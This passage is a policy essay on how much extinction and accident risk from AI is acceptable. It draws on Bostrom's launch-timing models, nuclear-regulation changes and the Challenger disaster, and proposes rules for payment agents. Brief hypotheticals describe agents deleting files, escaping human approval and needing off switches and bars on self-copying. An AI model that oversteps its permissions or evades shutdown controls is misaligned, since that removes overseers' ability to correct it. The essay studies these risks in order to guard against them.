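The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make extinction risk a subject of serious study, reached a much more permissive result by counting years of life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, and compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing.

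People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Compared with never launching, an immediate launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

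In Bostrom's main models, people can delay the launch while safety research lowers its risk. The models assume that each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before the launch. If launching now carries a 20% risk, people who die during another year of waiting lose an 80% chance of a very long life. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than about 2.5% × 80%, or 2 percentage points.

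This assumption overstates the harm of a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population and about a third of the model's rate. At the actual rate, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 0.6 percentage points. Further delay would do more harm as the people now alive grew older.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best delay is between a few months and a few years. An early launch is often best if safety progress is slow, because waiting achieves little, and is also best if progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low. Bostrom expects the fastest progress once researchers can study the finished system, so he suggests reaching that point quickly and then pausing before full deployment. The length of the pause should depend on safety tests. It should be longer if other medical research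 finds a way to slow ageing, since more people would then live through the delay.

Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He says a pause could backfire by pushing development into secret or military programmes, or by letting computing power accumulate for a sudden and more dangerous leap afterwards. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than young people who are healthy and comfortable.

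### Consent, future generations and fates worse than death

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper makes the surgery comparison without ever mentioning the patient's consent. He accepts that requiring agreement from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks agreement from a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable condition. He also expects that most people would find it absurd to risk everyone's death for a chance to live to 1,000, a guess about public opinion that pollsters could test.

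In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, critics objected that people now alive want their children to survive and humanity to continue, as well as long and good lives for themselves. Bostrom answered that the calculation could be part of a fuller moral view, and that governments spend much more on current citizens than on future ones. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That reply seems right, because even modest concern for future people has a large effect on Jones's one-off gamble.

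Let F be the weight we give to future people's welfare, and suppose they would eventually be equally well off with or without the AI. Extinction then destroys F, but success adds nothing to it, so the condition becomes

p ≤ 1 − (W₀ + F)/(W₁ + F)

If consumption rises tenfold and risk aversion is 2, giving future people ten times the weight of present people makes F equal to 60 and lowers the acceptable risk from 13% to 1.3%. The acceptable risk would be higher if success also lengthened future people's lives.

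*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive but not the loss of all future lives. The second claim depends on whether the AI systems' lives would have any value, which nobody knows, and the eight billion people would die in either case.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think governments shouldn't rely on arguments about the far future, because following them seriously would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Voters who disagree about future generations could still agree on that spending.

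Some people in the LessWrong discussion worry more about an outcome worse than extinction, such as a small group using AI to dominate everyone else forever. If failure is as bad as present life is good, its welfare is −6 instead of zero. For the same tenfold rise, 6.9(1 − p) − 6p must then be at least 6, which lowers the maximum acceptable risk, p, from 13% to 7%.

Catastrophe also removes the chance to correct mistakes. The FDA could let natalizumab back on the market with monitoring because patients and regulators were still there to learn from the first attempt. Repeating the gamble increases the total risk, so a 1% yearly risk of extinction becomes a 63% risk over a century. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* therefore compares accepting such risks to playing Russian roulette a hundred times in a row for prize money. The paper allows exceptions when the gamble would reduce other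 extinction risks or prevent a fate worse than death.

### The value of waiting

Passing Jones's one-off test shows that launching an AI now is better than never launching it, but launching later could be better still. Suppose an AI would raise consumption tenfold, and that ten years of safety research would cut its extinction risk from 10% to 2%. If people discount the future at 2% a year, the next ten years carry about 18% of the total value. With a risk aversion of 2, the options compare as follows:

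| Choice | Calculation | Expected welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never launch | 6 | 6.00 |
| Launch now | 0.9 × 6.9 | 6.21 |
| Launch in ten years at 2% risk | 0.18 × 6 + 0.82 × 0.98 × 6.9 | 6.62 |
| Launch in ten years at 10% risk | 0.18 × 6 + 0.82 × 0.9 × 6.9 | 6.17 |

Waiting is the best choice if it lowers the risk, and worse than launching now if it doesn't. The example leaves out deaths during the delay that the AI could have prevented.

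Gan argues that a delay in AI development is worthwhile only if researchers use the extra time to make later models safer. Some of the danger comes from each month that a powerful model is running, and some from each step to a stronger model. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so on its own it increases the total danger.

Gan's scenario covers the 18 months from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. If development proceeds at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. In one alternative, a company spends the first year using all its computing power for safety research, then resumes its original development schedule a year late. The risk falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as in the scenario's central assumption. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received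 over five years, including all the value from the first two years. Nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes, so the 8% is only what the scenario's assumptions imply.

A developer may also deploy sooner than the public would want. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. For example, an ageing chief executive hoping for a cure might reasonably launch earlier than a parent of young children would choose.

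### Proposed ceilings on extinction risk

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Bostrom could reply that AI, unlike a flight, might save people who would otherwise die. But nobody can opt out of extinction the way a patient can refuse risky surgery.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, has proposed a much lower limit. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if an acceptable chance of nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, the limit for extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports similar testimony from Russell, who said that leading experts' estimates of the risk were nowhere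 near that low. The 2025 article gives estimates of 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai and 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

Russell's starting point is stricter than most nuclear regulation. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, national limits for reactor core damage range from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 a year. Only the French and Russian limits for a large release of radioactivity reach one in ten million. Applying Russell's steps to the American limit for core damage would give an extinction limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

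A different extrapolation gives a far stricter limit. HSE's limit is one accident with 50 or more deaths every 5,000 years. If the allowed frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, an accident that kills eight billion people may happen at most once in 800 billion years.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published tentative proposals for slowing American AI development. Gan reports that one option would cap the existential risk each leading company poses at, for example, 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

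| Basis for the ceiling | Extinction risk allowed per year |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project's example, for one company | about 11% |
| Russell's reasoning from nuclear power | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |
| HSE's industrial limit, extended to eight billion deaths | 1 in 800 billion |

The first two ceilings differ by a factor of at least 11 million, largely because Russell asks what risk humanity would accept, while the AI Futures Project also wants to keep a rival from taking the lead. The project's example cap might reduce the danger in a race, but a public that rejects a one-in-ten chance of extinction wouldn't accept it. If three leading companies were each at the cap, the combined risk would reach about 30% in a year.

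No test could show that an agent meets Russell's limit, since even supporting a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million independent trials. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* warns that strict numbers could lead regulators to ask for "fake low probabilities" backed by clever experiments. In practice, Russell's limit would prohibit any system that could plausibly cause extinction until someone found a way to prove it safe.

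### When the harm has no upper limit

ALARP requires every safeguard against the seemingly infinite harm that Feakins and colleagues describe, and almost every safeguard against a harm that is finite but astronomical. Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 estimate that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies a future of at least 10 million billion lives. At $10 million per life, 100 million lives would be worth $1,000 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. Almost no safeguard's cost could be grossly disproportionate to a benefit that large.

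The same arithmetic can justify recklessness. Suppose an agent adds one in a billion to the chance of extinction, but its medical research might prevent a pandemic that would have a two-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. With a future that large, the agent saves an expected 10 million lives. If the two guesses were reversed, it would lose an expected 10 million. No evidence could settle which guess is larger, yet either result would outweigh everything a regulator could measure about the agent.

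Counting only people alive today, as ordinary cost-benefit analysis does, can keep the sums manageable. Eight billion lives at $10 million each are worth $80 quadrillion, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth $80 billion. With an ALARP multiplier of 10, a developer would have to adopt any such safeguard costing up to $800 billion. This standard is very demanding, but it can distinguish between safeguards by cost. The limit still depends on the probability, and would fall to $800 million if the safeguard removed only a one-in-a-billion risk.

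A ceiling on extinction risk also depends on a probability nobody can measure. A regulator could instead set conditions that inspectors can check. For example, an agent might have to run only on computers its developer can switch off, be unable to copy itself elsewhere, and gain wider access only in steps people can reverse. Meeting these conditions wouldn't prove the risk was below one in 100 million. But an agent confined to reading medical scans has no plausible way to cause extinction, so a regulator could weigh its benefits against its risks in the ordinary way.

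## Why benefit-based limits drift upward and what can hold them

Conditions such as a working off switch protect people only if regulators still enforce them after an agent becomes valuable. If they don't, accepted risk drifts upward for several reasons, most of which don't require anyone to act in bad faith.

### Growth, reliance and rivals

The simplest reason these limits drift upward is that the rule R ≤ qB doubles the permitted risk whenever the benefit doubles. If the growth comes from new customers, each customer's risk may stay the same. But suppose agents run a chemical warehouse whose value doubles every year while the neighbours stay the same. If the rule at first allows each neighbour a yearly risk of death of one in a million, it allows 32 in a million after five years and 128 in a million after seven, which is above the British ceiling of 100 in a million for the public. Capping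 the rule at that ceiling stops the rise in the seventh year, after the permitted risk has grown a hundredfold.

A regulator could lower q as benefits grow. The shipping benchmark fell sevenfold, but a higher estimate of ticket revenue cancelled most of the effect.

Reliance makes an agent hard to withdraw. Suppose a hospital group's agent schedules operations and saves $20 million a year, and the regulator accepts one expected death per $10 million of benefit, so the agent may cause up to two deaths a year. The group dismisses its human schedulers, and later evidence shows that the agent causes five deaths a year. Switching it off would now cost $20 million a year in lost savings plus a one-off $60 million in cancelled operations. A regulator who looks one year ahead sees a cost of $80 million, which would justify eight deaths, and leaves the agent on. Over six years, switching it off would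 cost $180 million, which would justify 18 deaths, but the agent would cause 30. The regulator should therefore switch it off, but will keep leaving it on if each review looks only one year ahead.

Rivals can raise the baseline against which a new model's risk is judged. If each new model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already on sale, the permitted danger can reach 2.6 times its original level after ten releases. Companies can also widen the exceptions that let them follow a rival. GovAI traces how one such exception widened in Anthropic's policy. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if a competitor was on track to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

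### Challenger and the evidence of past success

A run without accidents can also lead people to accept more risk. The best-documented case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

Engineers had known about the problem for years. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas slightly eroded an O-ring. By 1985 it had burned through a primary seal on one flight and damaged the backup. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996), a sociologist's history, explains how NASA came to accept this damage. Each time it appeared, engineers acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. They compared each new result with what they had accepted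 last time instead of with the original design, which allowed no damage, so the standard moved a little with every review.

Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. It differs from recklessness because the people involved believed they had good evidence. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, from the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Vaughan's view that engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced them the shuttle was safe. Vaughan called the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment". NASA staff also followed every prescribed procedure, according to the magazine Astronomy, so stricter enforcement wouldn't have helped.

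The shuttle's successful flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th launch, and by the formula for clean test records, the 24 earlier flights ruled out only failure rates above about 12%. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

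The burden of proof had also moved to the engineers who objected to the launch. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they warned about the cold weather but lacked the data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe. A careful organisation would instead have asked for data showing that it was safe.

The same could easily happen with agents. An agent might delete a customer's files, and after the company restores them from a backup, the review might conclude that backups make such deletions acceptable. If the next deletion is larger, reviewers may compare it with the previous one. The agent's benefits strengthen the tendency to approve, because approval keeps a valuable service running. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that outside pressures "trickle down through the organisation" in subtle ways, so an engineer may approve without being ordered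 to.

### American radiation rules and the demand for power

Limits can also change openly once they obstruct something people want. Recent changes to nuclear regulation are a useful example, partly because AI's demand for electricity helped prompt them.

For about 50 years, American users of radioactive material have had to keep doses below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a requirement similar to Britain's ALARP. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which specified precautions begin at specified doses. ASNT, a professional society for industrial testing, says the change could take effect in early 2027 if the NRC adopts it.

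The NRC's stated reasons mostly concern how people apply ALARA. It said operators had often cut doses "without a reasonable stopping point", the standard was too subjective, and inspectors could enforce it inconsistently. But it was also responding to an executive order from President Trump that called for American nuclear capacity to grow from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The NRC listed global competition in "energy-intensive technologies like artificial intelligence" among the factors that demanded urgent action.

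Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the NRC still considers the linear no-threshold model the most appropriate basis for radiation protection. The model assumes that every dose adds proportionately to cancer risk. In 2021, the agency refused petitions to drop ALARA on the grounds that the standard required only reasonable measures. It could have clarified "reasonable" this time, but it concluded that doing so would probably leave the disputes unresolved, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

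NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the agency was removing ambiguity and leaving dose limits unchanged. The main limits do stay at 5 rem a year for workers and 100 millirem for the public, where a chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem. But Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) describes several provisions that loosen protection around them:

- A worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if the five-year average stayed below it.
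- The limit for radioactive releases would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year. By the NRC's figures, this raises the added risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 4 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000.
- A plant that exceeded 25 millirem could propose a new level for itself, below 100, if its analysis showed that reducing its releases wasn't worth the cost.

The last provision lets a limit move because a plant has exceeded it. The NRC expects real doses to be far lower, because its calculation assumes a person living at the plant's boundary.

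Protection can also weaken less visibly, when a regulator removes one of two safeguards that depended on each other. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that workers receive no more than 2 rem a year on average. McDermott (2026) reports in *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* that the NRC had earlier declined to match this, partly because American workers already received less. With ALARA in place, average doses were well below the NRC's cap of 5 rem, so the loose cap did little harm. If the NRC removes ALARA, workers will have less protection even though the cap stays the same. A regulator of agents could make the same mistake by allowing large payments because a person approves each one, then dropping the approvals because the payments are within the limit.

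The NRC published its reasons and invited comments, so its proposal is an open decision and not upward drift in the strict sense. What happened at the Department of Energy, which oversees its own reactors, is less clear. In January, Camacho (2026), in *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects*, revealed an internal memo that dropped ALARA to help private reactor developers. Days later the department denied having removed or modified the standard (ExchangeMonitor, *DOE denies ditching ALARA*, 2026). By July, McDermott was reporting that the department had stopped using ALARA, and Zhang was reporting that it had rewritten its rules without public rulemaking. This change is much closer to upward drift because outsiders had to piece it together from a leaked memo.

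### Britain's nuclear reset

In Britain, too, power for AI was a stated reason to reform nuclear regulation, though one of many. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, commissioned by the government, the economist John Fingleton (2025) called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and put much of the blame on excessive caution. His reasons for reform were energy security, climate targets, defence and economic growth. Under growth, he mentioned the heavy demand that AI data centres will place on the electricity grid.

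Fingleton recommended replacing the "gross disproportion" test with a proportionality test that would consider, among other factors, whether a safeguard "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place". ALARP normally leaves out the value of the activity. The new test would include it, so a company could argue against a safeguard by showing how desirable its product was. The lorry-routing agent, which escaped human approval when chemical prices doubled, would be easier to exempt under this test.

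The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) accepted the recommendations in principle but described a narrower legal change. It promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and said the government wasn't reviewing legal dose limits or the tolerability of risk framework. The government also plans to give the safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a legal objective to further its goals for growth, climate and national security. Ministers describe these changes as smarter regulation rather than deregulation.

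The Centre for British Progress judged that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly by the end of September (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). Some clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late.

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026) that the reforms play down safety risks and never compare nuclear power with cheaper, faster alternatives. If wind farms could supply most of the same electricity, the benefit that might justify a riskier reactor would be much smaller.

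### When a looser limit is a correction

Some old limits were probably too strict. British inspectors' guidance sets a target dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year for a member of the public near a nuclear site. Fingleton explains that this is a one-in-a-million risk of death divided by a 5% risk per sievert. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, 130 times as much. Regulators also tightened their dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, even though estimates of the harm had hardly changed. The developers of one reactor design added expensive filters that reduced releases by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

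Too much caution about one danger can also increase another. Kathryn Higley, president of America's National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told McDermott that a worker in full protective equipment moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could do more harm than a low dose of radiation. A regulator who rejected every looser limit as upward drift could never correct a limit that was too strict.

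A useful test for telling correction from drift is whether the change would still be justified if the activity had become no more valuable. Part of the NRC's case passes this test. The agency gives $5,200 as an example of a reasonable cost for avoiding one person-rem (a dose of one rem to one person). At a 5% risk of death per sievert, or 1 in 2,000 per rem, that comes to $10.4 million per death prevented, close to the value American agencies commonly use. The NRC says many operators spend well above its benchmark, which would be wasteful whether or not data centres were being built.

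Other parts do less well. Amir Bahadori, a radiation protection specialist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that the industry's expected saving of $9.53 million a year was "quite small", and that workers who felt less safe might demand enough extra pay to cancel the saving. The NRC also treated uncertainty unevenly. It used uncertainty about the effects of low doses to support removing ALARA. But when an advisory body recommended cutting the limit for the lens of the eye from 15 rem a year to 5, the NRC called the evidence preliminary and left the limit alone. It had a reason, noting that the existing limit was already below the estimated threshold for damage. But a regulator that loosens limits under uncertainty and waits for firmer evidence before tightening them will accept more risk over time.

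On this evidence, both countries had good reason to clarify when operators may stop reducing doses. The case for abolishing ALARA is weaker, because the NRC had rejected a similar request five years earlier while using the same model of harm. Fingleton's "desirable activity" factor is the hardest to defend as a correction, because it would relax a safeguard even when regulators had learned nothing new about its cost or the danger.

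### Ways to hold a limit

A ceiling is easiest to set before the benefits are known, when no company has yet built a business that it would restrict, and harder to keep afterward. Anthropic adopted strict commitments in 2023 but dropped its promise to pause in 2026, once the drawbacks of keeping it alone looked too great. Companies can also come under pressure to avoid finding that a model has reached a limit. GovAI reports Anthropic's own argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards. An outside body should therefore run the tests. A law could also require any looser ceiling to wait two years before taking effect, so that no company could raise it for a product it was about to launch. The delay would also slow needed corrections, which is acceptable for ceilings on severe harm but not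 for every technical rule.

Like Europe's aim for air traffic accidents, a cap on total risk across all deployments stops growth from loosening the limit. Benefits can still influence who uses the allowance. If regulators auctioned shares of it, operators of the most valuable agents would buy them, and the total would stay the same. The United States has capped sulphur dioxide from power stations in this way since 1995. Inspectors can measure sulphur dioxide in a chimney, but nobody can measure a small chance of catastrophe. A company could evade a cap on estimated risk by producing lower estimates, or by not reporting agents it keeps for internal use. For rare disasters, capping something countable, such as the number of agents with access to payment systems, would be safer.

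Benchmarks that tighten as practice improves work against drift, but they can tighten without making anyone noticeably safer, as the British targets of 2006 did. They also give companies a reason to hide what they can do, because a company that halves its accident rate is then given a stricter limit. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Basing each company's limit on its rivals' results weakens that incentive, but the rivals must be comparable. Fingleton describes inspectors who challenged one reactor design because it didn't meet a lifting limit from Sizewell B, a fundamentally different design. One alternative needed a ramp structure 230 metres long, and the regulator eventually accepted the original plan. A sensible benchmark would tighten only where the improvement is worth its cost.

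If separate bodies estimate benefits and risks, enthusiasm about an agent is less likely to lower the risk estimate. The United States learned this from the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Britain's plan for the Office for Nuclear Regulation moves partly in the opposite direction. Fingleton would defend this by arguing that the present system "punishes failure but cannot reward success", so a body that considers only risk will be too cautious. A third body could address this by weighing the two estimates in public. Separation would offer little protection if one minister appointed and funded all three bodies, or if the risk team knew what risk figure the project needed for approval. Publishing the risk estimate before the benefit estimate would help with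 the second problem.

If permissions expire, someone has to decide again whether to grant them. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of high-risk industries, Behrens and Özcan note that nuclear operators in the United States and France have to extend their licences, and that French operators must submit regular safety reviews. Renewal can become automatic if people depend on the service, or if reviewers compare this year's results only with last year's, as NASA's did. Reviewers should compare them with the original limit, and the operator should prove each year that customers could manage without the agent. Governments also miss deadlines, as Britain did with its definitions of risk. If a permission expires before the regulator has decided, a short extension with no further growth is fairer than a sudden shutdown or an indefinite renewal.

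### Loosening on safety evidence

A regulator can also make evidence of safety the only reason to relax a safeguard. Suppose a state lets an AI prescribe from a short list of topical acne treatments, under supervision that loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400. Physicians then check a weekly sample.

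The state fixes these stages in advance, and they depend on the number of patients treated, not on how much money the service makes. The short list also limits how much harm one mistake can do. But the number of patients is a weak measure of safety. A hundred prescriptions without a serious error rule out only error rates above about 3%, and 500 rule out only rates above about 0.6%. If the AI made one serious error per 1,000 patients, it would have a 61% chance of making none in the first 500. That much evidence may be enough for skin creams but would be far too little for blood thinners.

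A company could get through such stages by treating the simplest patients first or by installing a new model after the 500th. Reviewers might also start approving everything after seeing a few hundred good decisions. A regulator could require a realistic mix of patients, restart the count after any major change to the model, and slip known errors into the queue to check that reviewers catch them. The weekly sample should be a percentage, because physicians who check 20 prescriptions a week see a fifth of the decisions at 100 patients a week but only one in 500 at 10,000. A serious error should also send the service back a stage, because a schedule that can only loosen builds upward drift into the regulator's own plan.

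### Rules for a service that grows tenfold

These remedies work better together, as an invented example shows. A company sells agents that pay bills for small businesses. In the first year, the agents make 10 million payments and save $2 on each, or $20 million. They also cause 20 serious accidents, meaning payments to the wrong account that nobody can recover. That is one accident in 500,000 payments, compared with one in 100,000 when people pay bills by hand. Small businesses make 200 million payments a year, so people make the other 190 million and cause 1,900 accidents, which brings the market total to 1,920.

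A few years later the agents make 100 million payments and save $4 on each. The benefit is now $400 million, 20 times the original figure. If the limit scales with the benefit, it rises from 20 accidents at launch to 400, and the allowed risk per payment doubles.

Suppose the regulator had instead adopted these rules before launch:

1. **Total.** Accidents across the whole market, by people and agents together, may not exceed 1,920 a year.
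2. **Rate.** The agents may never do worse than 1 in 500,000. If a comparable rival keeps a better rate for a year, the company must match it or stop taking new customers, unless matching it would cost far more than the harm it prevents.
3. **Batch.** All copies of the agent together may send at most $5 million before a person checks the batch.
4. **New versions.** A person approves every payment by a new version until it has handled 300,000 varied payments without a serious error, counting errors the person catches. That supports a rate at least as good as people's.
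5. **Expiry.** Permission lapses each year. To renew it, the company must meet the launch limits and show that customers could switch to another method within a week.
6. **Estimates.** Banks report the accidents to a risk office, which publishes its figures before a separate office estimates the savings. Savings can affect whether the service may run at all, but not rules 1 to 5.

By the time the service has grown tenfold, a rival has reached a rate of one accident per million payments, which the company can match at a reasonable cost.

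| | Launch | After growth, benefit-scaled rule | After growth, the six rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' payments a year | 10 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Accidents allowed for agents | 20 | 400 | 100 |
| Allowed rate | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Accidents in the whole market | 1,920 | up to 1,400 | up to 1,100 |
| Most the agents can send between checks | $5 million | no limit | $5 million |

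The rules allow useful growth. Even if no rival had improved, the agents could have expanded at their original accident rate. They would then have caused 180 accidents over the extra 90 million payments, compared with 900 if people had handled them. The cap on the total has little effect while agents replace people, but it would matter if cheap agents led businesses to make many more payments.

The batch rule protects against a flaw that all the copies share, because such a flaw would show up in the accident rate too late. If the average payment is $1,000, the company needs 2,000 checks a year at launch and 20,000 after growth, or about one every 26 minutes. At $50 a check, the yearly cost rises from $100,000 to $1 million but falls as a share of the savings. The company would probably still ask for a higher limit, because frequent pauses annoy customers. Under these rules it could get one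 by showing, for example, that banks could now recover much larger sums, but not by showing that its agents now saved $400 million a year.
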